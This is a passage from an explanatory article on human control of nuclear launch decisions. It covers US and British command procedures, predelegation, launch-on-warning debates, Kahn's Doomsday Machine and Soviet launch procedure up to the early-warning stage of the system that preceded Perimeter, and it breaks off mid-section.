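# Human control of nuclear launch decisions and the Soviet Dead Hand system

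## What a nuclear launch decision consists of and where people stand in it

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state relies on to order the use of its nuclear weapons or to hold them back. As far as outsiders can tell, every nuclear-armed state leaves the launch order to people, and most of them have said publicly that this will not change. Perimeter, popularly called Dead Hand, is the closest known system to a machine that retaliates by itself. The Soviet Union built it as a backup command system so that its missiles could still be launched after an attack had killed the leadership.

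A launch involves several decisions, so it is hard to say whether a given system leaves the decision to people. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the leader's order as the end of a long process that runs through many interdependent systems. The American process is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list the five functions the Pentagon assigns to it: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and keeping them trained and maintained. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes an estimate that about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the president's authority to order a launch.

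### From sensor to missile

Machines do almost all of the detection. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of the American chain. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and send it to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command; Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars at five sites, from California to Greenland and Britain, detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. The satellites and radars rely on different physics, so a single fault is unlikely to produce false readings from both.

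Computers and people share the work of assessment. Computers compare the tracks and estimate where the missiles came from and where they will land. Duty crews then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way, and can consider information that radar doesn't provide, such as intelligence reports or the state of relations with the country in question. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that progressively more senior people then join a conference call until it reaches the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officer would probably bring in the president immediately. A machine could do the assessment instead by applying a threshold, such as a certain number of tracks on both kinds of sensor. Whoever set the threshold would have made the judgement in advance, without knowing the circumstances.

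The president makes the decision and needs nobody's consent. Military planners prepare a book of strike options in peacetime, lawyers review the options, and an aide carries the book near the president at all times. The president can pick an option, ask for a new one if time allows, or do nothing.

The president then authenticates the order by reading out a code from a card, the "biscuit". This code proves the president's identity but does not itself unlock anything. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. This takes about a minute. Computers could do nearly all of the authentication and transmission, since both consist of matching codes and sending text.

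Execution requires more people to act than any other stage. Launch crews open a safe and compare the codes in the message with those on a sealed card. On a missile submarine, four officers reportedly have to take part, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order. On land, five crews of two officers share control of each squadron of 50 missiles. They enter the plan number, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together, and the missiles can launch within two minutes of the order's arrival. Each crew's key-turn counts as a vote, and two votes are enough, so the squadron would still launch if the six officers in the other three crews refused. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

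So the crews are a strong barrier against a launch that nobody ordered, but a much weaker one against a mistaken order, because the codes show only that the order is genuine.

All this assumes that the president is responding to a warning of an attack. The president can also order a strike when no attack is on the way, which the political scientist Peter Feaver describes as the president waking the military. The steps from the order onwards are the same, but there is no deadline, and Kehler expected officers to use the time to ask questions.

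### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for the human role comes from debates about conventional weapons. The Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) sets out three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A human-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its operators can stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched these categories to the more familiar "loop" phrases, which the directive does not use: human in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for supervised ones, and out of the loop where no person has any input. The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, and the definition quoted in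 DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) is nearly the same.

These definitions fit nuclear weapons badly. They turn on who selects the target, and nuclear planners select most targets long before any crisis. What remains open is whether to fire, and when. The directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform for itself. On a literal reading, a machine that launched missiles on its own at targets chosen by officers years earlier might count as semi-autonomous. (The directive also defines target selection as determining that a target "is to be engaged", which points the other way.)

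A stricter test suits the nuclear case better. A person is in the loop if the weapon is not launched until that person takes a positive action, such as giving an order or turning a key. A person is on the loop if the system will act by itself but the person can stop it. If neither is true, people are out of the loop.

A launch system can be fully automatic or semi-automatic. Once someone switches on a fully automatic system, it runs from sensor reading to launch without further human action. A semi-automatic system carries out some steps itself but needs a person to act at one or more of the others. Neither needs artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch uses "automatic" only for machines that follow a fixed sequence in a structured setting, such as the Phalanx gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. A few sensors wired to a simple rule would meet that description.

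The term "semi-automatic" is of little use without specifying which step a person performs. In one such system, a leader gives the order and machines fire the missiles without crews. In another, a computer concludes that an attack has happened and sends valid codes to crews, who turn the keys. Both systems have a human in the loop, but in the second no person makes the decision to launch, and the only people involved are officers with a genuine-looking order and perhaps no other information. Timing also matters, because a leader who switches on an automatic system during a crisis takes a positive action possibly hours before anyone knows whether there will be an attack.

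### The time available

A missile fired from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Detection, assessment, briefing, decision and launch all have to happen in that time if the president wants to respond before the warheads land. Analysts cited in that paper estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time.

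A 1975 RAND Corporation study found that American land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records. If an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the president must therefore decide by about minute 23. Before then, crews have to assess the warning, and somebody has to find the president, set up a secure line and explain the options. Radar confirmation arrives only around minute ten. If the missile takes 15 minutes, about eight minutes are left for everything that comes before the order. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

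Launch procedures can use up the time available for a decision as easily as missile flight does. Analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas calculated that launch crews needed 11 minutes to receive, check and carry out an order, because Air Force doctrine called for every crew to be ready before any crew fired. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, thought this was out of date and put the figure at three minutes at most. The command posts might have less time than the silos. A 1981 Pentagon study examined a submarine attack that hit the command system 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. It found no combination of equipment and procedure fast enough to get an order out.

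### Launching early or waiting

Governments have three broad answers to this time limit, and they differ mainly in how much evidence the leader has when giving the order.

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. This allows a country to use missiles in fixed silos that the attacker would otherwise destroy. Harold Brown, later the US defense secretary, argued in the early 1970s that just having this capability would make an attack on the silos unattractive. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, called the practice "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. He and others worried above all about false alarms, and both superpowers had several.

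Launch under attack, in its narrower sense, means waiting until the first explosions confirm the attack and then firing while it continues. The National Security Archive notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the term identically to launch on warning, as a launch before the first warhead arrives, while Strategic Air Command reserved it for a launch that waited for confirmation. The distinction matters because an explosion is much better evidence than a radar track, but waiting for one means losing some missiles and perhaps the command posts. By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had made this option more plausible by hardening some of its missiles against nearby nuclear explosions.

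Retaliation after ride-out is a second strike: a country absorbs the whole attack and then launches whatever weapons survive. It depends mostly on submarines, along with any bombers that took off in time. It removes the risk of launching in response to a false alarm. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) argued that the United States should give up launch on warning and build a command system robust enough for this kind of retaliation.

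American policy has never settled on one of these. Pentagon analysts wrote in 1978 that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so", but the following year's war plan included a launch-under-attack option. In his directive on the subject, Reagan ruled out relying irrevocably on launch on warning but insisted that Soviet planners remain unsure what the United States would do.

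### Always and never

Feaver calls the underlying difficulty the always/never dilemma. In his Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), he explained that deterrence requires high assurance that a country can always deliver a nuclear strike, even after a devastating attack. If an enemy believes that a first strike would leave the arsenal unusable, it has a reason to strike early. But there must also never be an accidental or unauthorised detonation, because even one could set off a catastrophe. Measures that serve one requirement tend to undermine the other. For example, a lock that stops a thief can also stop a legitimate crew that has lost contact with headquarters.

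In peacetime a state can live with this tension fairly comfortably. A decapitating attack, meaning a strike to kill the leaders or cut the communications needed to order retaliation, makes it acute. The obvious way to secure "never" is to let only one person give the launch order and only a few channels carry it. But each restriction leaves an attacker with less to destroy to prevent retaliation. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, warns in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) that if the president dies before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor will be very difficult.

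Decapitation, the loss of leaders who can order a launch or of their contact with the forces, creates a stronger temptation to automate than the shortage of time does. A state can ease the time pressure without adding a machine to the chain by putting enough missiles in submarines, accepting the loss of its silos, and waiting out the attack before it retaliates. But waiting makes the decapitation problem worse, because retaliation then depends on someone with authority surviving the attack and being able to reach the forces.

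A state can deal with the second problem in several ways while keeping people in charge. One is to make the command system harder to destroy. The United States keeps an airborne command post ready to take off within minutes, and another type of aircraft can launch the land-based missiles if their underground control centres are out of action. Another is predelegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, so that an attacker would have too many people to kill. Feaver objects that this also raises the chance that someone unauthorised, or merely confused in battle, will use the weapons. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado argues that delegating early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely.

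Winnefeld proposes a third option, which he calls "decide under attack". The president would order a response that begins some hours later, and could cancel it if the warning proved false. If the president died in the meantime, the response would go ahead. Winnefeld stresses that this would not be automatic, unlike the Russian Dead Hand as press and experts describe it. By the test of positive action he is right, because a person gives the order. After that, though, the president is only on the loop, and the launch goes ahead unless the president cancels it. Winnefeld considers the danger of a mistaken launch remote, since it would require a false warning, a presidential order and the loss of the president or the command system to coincide.

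Automation goes one step further and has a machine give the launch order if the leader is dead. Its appeal is that killing any particular person no longer prevents retaliation, and no subordinate holds launch authority in the meantime. The drawback is that "never" would then depend on sensors and on rules written in advance. Feaver told the senators that it had been technically possible for decades to take people out of the launch sequence, and that every generation of strategic leaders had understood this would be "foolhardy in the extreme". He said that people add risks of their own but may also catch a mistake.

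## How the United States and Britain kept people in the decision, 1945 to the 1980s

In the summer of 1945 no rule reserved the atomic bomb to the American president. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, approved the order for the strikes on Japan, and Harry Truman did little more than let existing plans go ahead. Under a 1943 agreement, the United States also needed Britain's consent to use the bomb against any other country. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history of the rule from The President and the Bomb, dates its origin to 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. The head of the Manhattan Project reported that another bomb could be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the army chief of staff, replied that it was not to be released "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that the thought of wiping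 out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

### Civilian custody

At first, American commanders could not carry out a nuclear attack on their own because they did not have the bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left finished bombs with a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, unless the president ordered their transfer. Early bombs also had their nuclear core in a separate capsule, and without the capsule an accident with the rest of the bomb could not cause a nuclear explosion.

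The armed forces wanted custody of the bombs. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) follow the dispute through the Berlin crisis of 1948 in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a once-secret history written for the Pentagon. Truman told James Forrestal, the defense secretary, that he did not propose to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one. At the White House on 21 July, the military argued that whoever had to deliver the bomb should have custody of it, and that authority should not be divided. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that the bomb was no ordinary weapon. Forrestal's *Meeting at the White House* (1948) records that Truman said responsibility for using the bomb was his and he proposed to keep it.

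Lilienthal's *Meeting with the President* (1948) describes the same fifteen minutes more vividly. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, complained that spending 98 per cent of the atomic energy money on weapons made no sense if nobody was going to use them. Lilienthal thought that if Truman had doubts about trusting the military with the bomb, this performance could not have reassured him.

Truman turned the military down two days later. He cited public policy and the link between custody and weapons research, but he told Forrestal privately that the coming election had also influenced his decision. That September the National Security Council put presidential authority into a formal policy paper for the first time.

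Civilian custody did not last. After the Korean War began, Truman let the military store bomb casings abroad while the cores stayed in America. In April 1951 he released nine complete bombs, assigning them personally to the Air Force chief of staff as his representative. Wainstein and colleagues report that the Pentagon held nine weapons in 1952 against the Atomic Energy Commission's 823, but 8,337 against 3,968 by 1959. One reason for the change was speed, as the commission estimated in 1953 that a presidential order to hand over weapons would take 12 minutes just to reach the storage plant. Sealed weapons, with the core already inside, removed the remaining physical barrier.

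### Two people and a lock

Once the military had the weapons, the president's authority depended on procedure. The two-person rule, then called the two-man rule, required at least two people to be present at each stage of handling or operating a nuclear weapon. It was meant to stop one person who was disturbed, malicious or mistaken. The rule gives no protection against two people who agree to break it. The best-known example is the pair of officers in a missile control centre.

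Control was harder in Europe, where American nuclear weapons were assigned to allied forces. John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons there until they had plans for putting locks on them. According to the National Security Archive's account of declassified files, their officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon and about "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

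The lock was the permissive action link, a coded device that leaves a weapon inoperable until someone enters the right number. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out four possible aims for it in a memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), each technically harder than the one before:

- to stop a psychotic individual
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
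- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces under high tension or in actual combat
- to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures met the first aim at least in part. The last could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tampered with the lock. For the rest, he recommended quickly installing imperfect equipment: an electromechanical lock on larger bombs and warheads, and a combination lock over the arming plug's socket on some others. Kennedy chose the widest of five options, which covered all the weapons sent to NATO commands for both American and allied forces, at an estimated cost of $23.4 million.

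Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the number that opened a permissive action link. In an emergency, he noted, headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the old state of readiness. The government could therefore place the decision as high or as low in the chain of command as it liked. Commanders still disliked the idea. Wainstein and colleagues describe years of argument between the White House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff over whether such controls would make the weapons slower or less reliable when they were needed.

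### If the president was dead

These controls all made it harder to use a weapon without the president, but by 1960 Pentagon analysts were more worried about what would happen if there was no president. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which advised the Joint Chiefs, counted 14 places from which the political leadership or senior commanders could direct a nuclear war. It calculated that about 35 Soviet missiles of the mid-1960s would have a better than 90 per cent chance of destroying all 14. The legal line of succession was little help, because most of the successors also worked in Washington. They had instructions to telephone the Pentagon's war room if they believed the president was gone, so a middle-ranking officer on duty there might choose who held presidential power.

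Dwight Eisenhower's answer was predelegation. He had already authorised the use of nuclear weapons in air defence in the mid-1950s. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation, and by late 1959 he had signed off detailed instructions to a handful of senior commanders. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified texts, shows Eisenhower repeatedly tightening the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The main conditions were these:

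- There had to be a major attack on the United States or on large American forces abroad. Minor clashes did not count.
- The commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president or a successor, so far as this was consistent with preserving his command.
- The authority lapsed as soon as he could reach someone entitled to decide.
- He could not pass it down to lower commanders without specific presidential approval.
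- If the attack fell only on forces overseas, he could strike the attackers but not the Soviet Union itself.

The rules for air defence were looser. The National Security Archive calls the permission to fire on incoming bombers "almost automatic", since the explosions would happen high up or out at sea. The rules were strictest for an attack on Soviet territory, which the head of Strategic Air Command could order if the Soviet Union had struck the United States and nobody could reach the president. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, still partly censored, requires that the nuclear attack "in fact" have occurred and that the commander authenticate it by procedures the president had approved, so a warning alone was not enough. However, an attack on American forces abroad did not have to be nuclear, and a conventional Soviet advance that overwhelmed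 the American army in Germany would have qualified.

In 1960 the Joint Chiefs proposed an "explicit retaliatory doctrine", under which commanders would have displays of warning data and nuclear explosions, and would carry out an agreed response once an attack passed an agreed threshold. An officer would still have given the order, but most of the judgement would have gone into setting the threshold. Some of the hardware was under development, including the Bomb Alarm System, which placed three optical sensors around each of 97 sites, mostly in the United States, and reported nuclear flashes by telegraph line. It suffered from breakdowns and false alarms.

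The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group raised an objection to all advance instructions. A president could most easily give them for an all-out attack, but the commanders holding them would probably die in one. In a smaller attack the commanders might survive, but the president could not be confident that they would interpret events as he would have. The group considered it "dangerous in the extreme" to give such instructions to more junior officers, who had no means of assessing the situation.

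Predelegation was in force throughout the 1960s, but Wainstein and colleagues concluded that no president issued the explicit doctrine in that decade, and they found no record of whether the White House had approved the related proposals. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) explains that the secret was so closely held that even people writing top-secret studies could not discuss it.

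By 1968 the orders, now codenamed Furtherance, had become rigid. If the president was killed in an attack or could not be found, they required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Clark Clifford, the defense secretary, proposed allowing a limited response against one country and a conventional reply to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous" (Tom Johnson, *Notes of the President's Meeting*, 1968). The Joint Chiefs agreed with the change, and Lyndon Johnson approved it the next day. Until then, a human commander would have given the launch order, but his instructions were close to what a crude machine would have followed.

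### Aircraft, rockets and letters

Predelegation was of little use unless somebody with authority survived and could reach the forces, so the military looked for command posts that an enemy could not easily target. The Navy proposed a cruiser in Chesapeake Bay, the Army a train and the Air Force a converted tanker aircraft. The Air Force plan would have kept three aircraft on constant alert and put the president in the air within 15 minutes of a warning. The Joint Chiefs judged the ship and the aircraft feasible. Strategic Air Command also had its own flying headquarters, Looking Glass. From February 1961 until 1990, it kept one Looking Glass aircraft aloft at all times, with a general on board who could take over if the command posts on the ground were destroyed.

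Orders sent by ordinary radio might not reach every unit, so the United States also built a system to broadcast them from a rocket. Strategic Air Command asked for the Emergency Rocket Communications System in September 1961. The first version entered service in July 1963, on small rockets at three sites in Nebraska, according to FAS's *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)*. In 1967 the Air Force moved the system to Minuteman II missiles in Missouri, replacing the warhead with a radio package that had two transmitters. Fired on a very high trajectory, the missile would broadcast a recorded attack order to every bomber and missile unit within its line of sight. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* describes the system's purpose as letting "national and military leaders" send their orders when the other channels were gone. Missile crews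 would launch it after receiving a valid launch order, according to *Radio Apocalypse* (2025) on the electronics hobbyist site Hackaday.

In engineering terms this was a command missile, the same type of device the Soviet Union later used in Perimeter. The broadcast was automatic, but it repeated a decision a person had already made, so the rockets would have stayed in their silos if everyone with authority had died.

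Britain had less scope for such arrangements because it is small and close to the Soviet Union, and a few warheads on London could have destroyed the whole government. It had also depended on American promises. Britain had lost its wartime veto by 1948, and when Harold Macmillan asked in 1958 for an agreed procedure for launching retaliation, the Americans would commit only to a joint decision "in the light of the circumstances at the time". The National Security Archive notes that this left open the possibility of no consultation at all.

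At the end of the 1960s Britain moved its main nuclear force to submarines, with at least one always hidden at sea. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the captain of each missile submarine, and the letter stays locked in a safe on board. The captain may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that neither the prime minister nor the chosen deputy is alive to give orders. The captain's checks reportedly include whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The historian Peter Hennessy, who interviewed several of the people involved, reported that the possible instructions include retaliating, not retaliating, using the captain's own judgement, and joining an allied navy. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

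These "letters of last resort" are a form of predelegation, but unlike with the American kind, no outsider knows what they contain, so a letter may forbid the retaliation that the submarine exists to threaten. The arrangement needs no sensors, and the submarine can wait for days while its officers try to find out what has happened. However, the crew must be physically able to fire without a code from ashore, so Britain relied on its officers' discipline, whereas the Americans in Europe relied on locks.

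### Kahn's machine and Schelling's gamble

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, described a fully automatic alternative, the Doomsday Machine, as a thought experiment in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). For perhaps $10 billion, a country would bury a device that could destroy all human life and connect it to a computer that took readings from hundreds of sensors around the country. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, it would set off the device.

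Kahn then listed six qualities of a good deterrent. It should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine did better on the first four than any real weapon. Nothing could be more frightening, and an enemy could not hope that the other side would lose its nerve. Kahn was even willing to suppose that careful design could make accidents very unlikely. But the machine was not controllable. Kahn argued that planners must consider what happens if deterrence fails, and that with this machine failure kills too many people "and kills them too automatically", with nobody able to step in. He also objected to a version in which leaders held the switch instead of a computer, because he doubted that any country would pay to give a few individuals such power over the world.

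Part of this objection concerns scale. A device that kills only the attacker's population, or only fires an existing arsenal, is less absurd than one that ends human life. But Kahn also disliked a milder version, the Homicide Pact Machine, which would guarantee only that the two opponents destroyed each other. It ruled out any attempt to limit the damage once a war had started. His point about control therefore applies to much smaller machines, though with less force.

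The economist Thomas Schelling explained why a country might be tempted to automate retaliation. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a threat often fails because carrying it out would also hurt the country that made it. A country that has already lost its cities may gain nothing by destroying someone else's. One solution is commitment, which means arranging matters in advance so that one can no longer back down. An enemy who sees this knows that only he can still prevent disaster. A machine that retaliates without human approval is about as complete a commitment as a country could make.

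But Schelling also showed that a threat can work without being certain. A country can make what he called a "threat that leaves something to chance" by creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls. Suppose an aggressor stands to gain 1 if a move succeeds and lose 99 if it leads to war. With a probability *p* of war, the expected result is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 99, which is negative whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. The defender therefore only has to make a small risk of mutual destruction believable. That risk can come from a misread signal, a local commander, or leaders who act differently under pressure than they expected to.

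This weakens the case for automation considerably. The American garrison in West Berlin, one of Schelling's examples in *Arms and Influence* (1966), could not have held the city. It deterred an attack because its soldiers would have died in it, and no president could be sure of keeping out of the war that followed. People supplied both the commitment and the uncertainty. The drawback is that a policy that deters through risk has to keep some of the risk real.

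### The dispute over launch on warning

For two decades, officials in Washington argued in secret over whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's had landed. In the late 1950s, analysts for the National Security Council pointed out that bombers, unlike missiles, could be recalled. They doubted that the United States should ever launch "irrecallable" weapons on the word of a warning system alone. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, shared their doubts. According to a witness, he was furious when a general used launch on warning to justify a new satellite, and said that the United States would never do it while he was secretary, even if this meant building 10,000 missiles.

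Strategic Air Command's planners wrote in 1968 that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to a Soviet attempt to pin American missiles in their silos, though politically unacceptable for the time being. The next year a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, provided evidence against firing on warning. Half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. The new infrared satellites were expected to do much better, with perhaps one false alarm a year, but even that might still be too many for a system that could start a nuclear war.

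By the mid-1970s many officials preferred to leave it unclear whether the United States would launch on warning. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, called launch on warning dangerous and "accident prone". Henry Kissinger replied that procedures could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority. Brent Scowcroft added that it was no disadvantage for the United States to appear irrational to the Soviets on this point. This was close to Schelling's idea, though Scowcroft may not have had it in mind. RAND analysts had reached a similar position that year. They wanted the capability for its deterrent value but opposed announcing it, and they did not think saving the land-based missiles was worth "such an awesome commitment".

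The Pentagon nevertheless put the launch-under-attack option into the war plan in October 1979. William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, asked in a memorandum for its removal. He argued that the warning system was too poor to establish whether American missiles were under attack. He also thought the planners had barely considered the targets, since many of the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos and the strike could still provoke a major response. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first wave would destroy many of the warheads in the second.

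Odom's memorandum probably got no further than his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and the option remained in place. Only his first objection was about false alarms. The others concerned whether a fast reply was worth making at all, so they would have held even with perfect sensors. A few weeks later NORAD had a serious false alert, and satellite data helped show that no attack was under way. The incident supported the case for better sensors but also showed the risk of relying on them.

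### Why people stayed in the decision

These disputes were about which person should decide, how much time that person should have, and what should happen if he was dead. None was about replacing a person with a machine. Feaver may well be right that strategic leaders always knew it would be foolhardy to remove people, but the main support for this in the American papers is that they don't mention the idea.

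The evidence supports several narrower reasons for human control. Truman was horrified by what the bomb had done and did not trust the armed forces with it. Kennedy's officials feared that a deranged officer might use a weapon or that an ally might seize one. They also disliked the war plan they had inherited, which allowed little except firing everything at once. Wainstein and colleagues record that these officials called it "spasm war". They wanted a president who could choose among responses and perhaps stop the war. Almost everyone who examined the warning systems, except some of their advocates, also doubted that they were reliable enough. Better sensors could weaken that last reason, but the desire to choose a response after seeing what had happened does not depend on sensors in the same way.

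Other reasons came later. In 1950 Truman's White House stated that "by law" only the president could authorise use of the bomb, but there was no such statute. The President and the Bomb points out that the argument from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief appeared later still. The principle that a machine should never make such a decision, however reliable, appears mainly in more recent debates about autonomous weapons. Kahn came closest to it in 1960, when he wrote about a machine that nobody had proposed to build.

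## Soviet launch procedure and the fear of losing the leadership, 1950s to early 1980s

Much like the United States, the Soviet Union at first kept nuclear weapons away from the forces that would use them. The first bombs came as components that only specialist crews could assemble. For about a decade, the nuclear industry rather than the armed forces stored the components, assembled the weapons and delivered them. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Pavel Podvig (2025) infers that releasing the weapons would have required a joint decision by political and military leaders. Much of his account relies on inference because most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

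In 1958 a new branch of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, took over the nuclear weapons and kept them in its own depots. If an order came, its staff would take the warheads out, move them to an agreed point, and fit them to missiles or load them onto aircraft. The early missiles were kept on duty without warheads, and Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board. Navy crews, however, took custody of their nuclear torpedoes, because these had to sail with the ship.

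Orders went out by ordinary military cable or radio with a code, which the unit checked against one the General Staff had distributed in advance. Soviet weapons had no equivalent of the American permissive action link until much later. Until then, keeping warheads away from the missiles guarded against unauthorized use.

Missile silos ended this arrangement in the second half of the 1960s. A missile in a silo could stand ready to fire for long periods, but this was of little use without a warhead, so the directorate's units installed the warhead and handed the armed missile over to its crew. American sealed weapons had removed the same physical barrier about a decade earlier.

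### The "small civil war"

For most of the 1960s Soviet planners gave little thought to how they would use these missiles. According to Podvig, they assumed a crisis would give them time to raise readiness, send orders and, if necessary, delegate launch authority. They also assumed many missiles would survive an attack or be launched before it arrived. Andrei Grechko, who became defence minister in 1967, wanted to be able to pre-empt, that is, to strike an enemy who was preparing to strike. He and other commanders thought retaliation after a surprise attack would be nearly impossible, according to Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, opposed both pre-emption and launch on warning, and witnesses recalled that he forbade officials even to discuss the question.

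Rival design bureaus each promoted a missile together with a strategy that suited it, and the argument over which missiles to buy became known as the "small civil war". To settle the matter, the government set up a high-level commission, which recommended a "deep second strike", meaning retaliation after absorbing an enemy attack. This strategy favoured hardened silos and missiles with several warheads each.

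The Soviet Union considered launch on warning at this time and rejected it. Podvig gives two main reasons. First, American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, so many Soviet missiles would survive an attack. Second, Soviet radars stood on Soviet soil and would detect incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision, whereas the United States had radars in Greenland and Britain. Satellites, which the Soviet Union began developing in the early 1970s, could confirm an attack independently but would not add much time.

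Soviet planners also needed relatively few missiles to survive an attack, because they wanted to guarantee the destruction of a fairly small set of targets. In one document that Podvig cites, they estimated that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

It is less clear how far the generals accepted this strategy. For their Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed General Andrian Danilevich, who supervised the General Staff's main reference work on strategy. He told them that for some years after 1972 the staff planned for a first strike, because whoever struck first would win. Burr and Savranskaya report that pre-emption remained an option until the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Podvig, by contrast, maintains that the Soviet Union had neither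 the means nor a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces.

In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, Hines (1995) suggests how both accounts could be partly right. Soviet officers would have preferred to strike first but were deeply pessimistic about succeeding, so they prepared for launch on warning and for pure retaliation. Hines gives launch on warning more weight than Podvig does, but they agree that the Soviet Union could not count on striking first, so it had to be able to launch after an attack had begun.

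### Getting orders to the silos

The new strategy required a much better command system that could still deliver orders after an attack. Its designers also had to guard against unauthorised launches. They studied how many people should take part in a launch decision and set a rule that an unauthorised launch should be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig learned of this rule from Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s.

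The rule was a design target, and nobody could have tested whether the finished system met it. It covered only launches that the leadership had not ordered, so a valid order given because of a false alarm would not have broken it.

The Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, introduced an automated network called Signal to send orders from headquarters to the missile units. The orders were written in advance, so headquarters only had to select one and send it. A later version, Signal-A, which the Rocket Forces deployed in the 1980s, could deliver a launch order to an individual silo. Headquarters could then bypass command posts destroyed in an attack, as well as officers who might have questioned the order.

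Automatic transmission could also send an order that nobody had given. In the mid-1970s a technical fault generated an order to go to combat alert and sent it down the Rocket Forces' chain of command. About 30 command centres received it, but only one, in charge of a division, put its unit on alert. The others concluded it was a mistake and ignored the standard procedure. Their scepticism was useful that day, but in a real emergency it would have left most of the force at peacetime readiness.

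### From alarm to launch order

This work produced a launch procedure that split the leaders' decision into two parts, one before the attack was certain and one after. Podvig reconstructs the procedure largely from a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a former Rocket Forces officer who had worked on command systems.

In peacetime the Soviet system could not physically carry out a launch order. The launch process would begin with the early-warning network, whose first two radars, near Murmansk and Riga, began operating in August 1970. Computers generated the alarm and classified it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Ryabikhin (2019) explains in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the designers wanted as little human involvement as possible at this stage. They argued that leading specialists had written and checked the algorithm, whereas a duty operator had less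 training and might be in an emotional state. The operator could argue through a separate channel that an alarm was mistaken, but the computer set the threat level.

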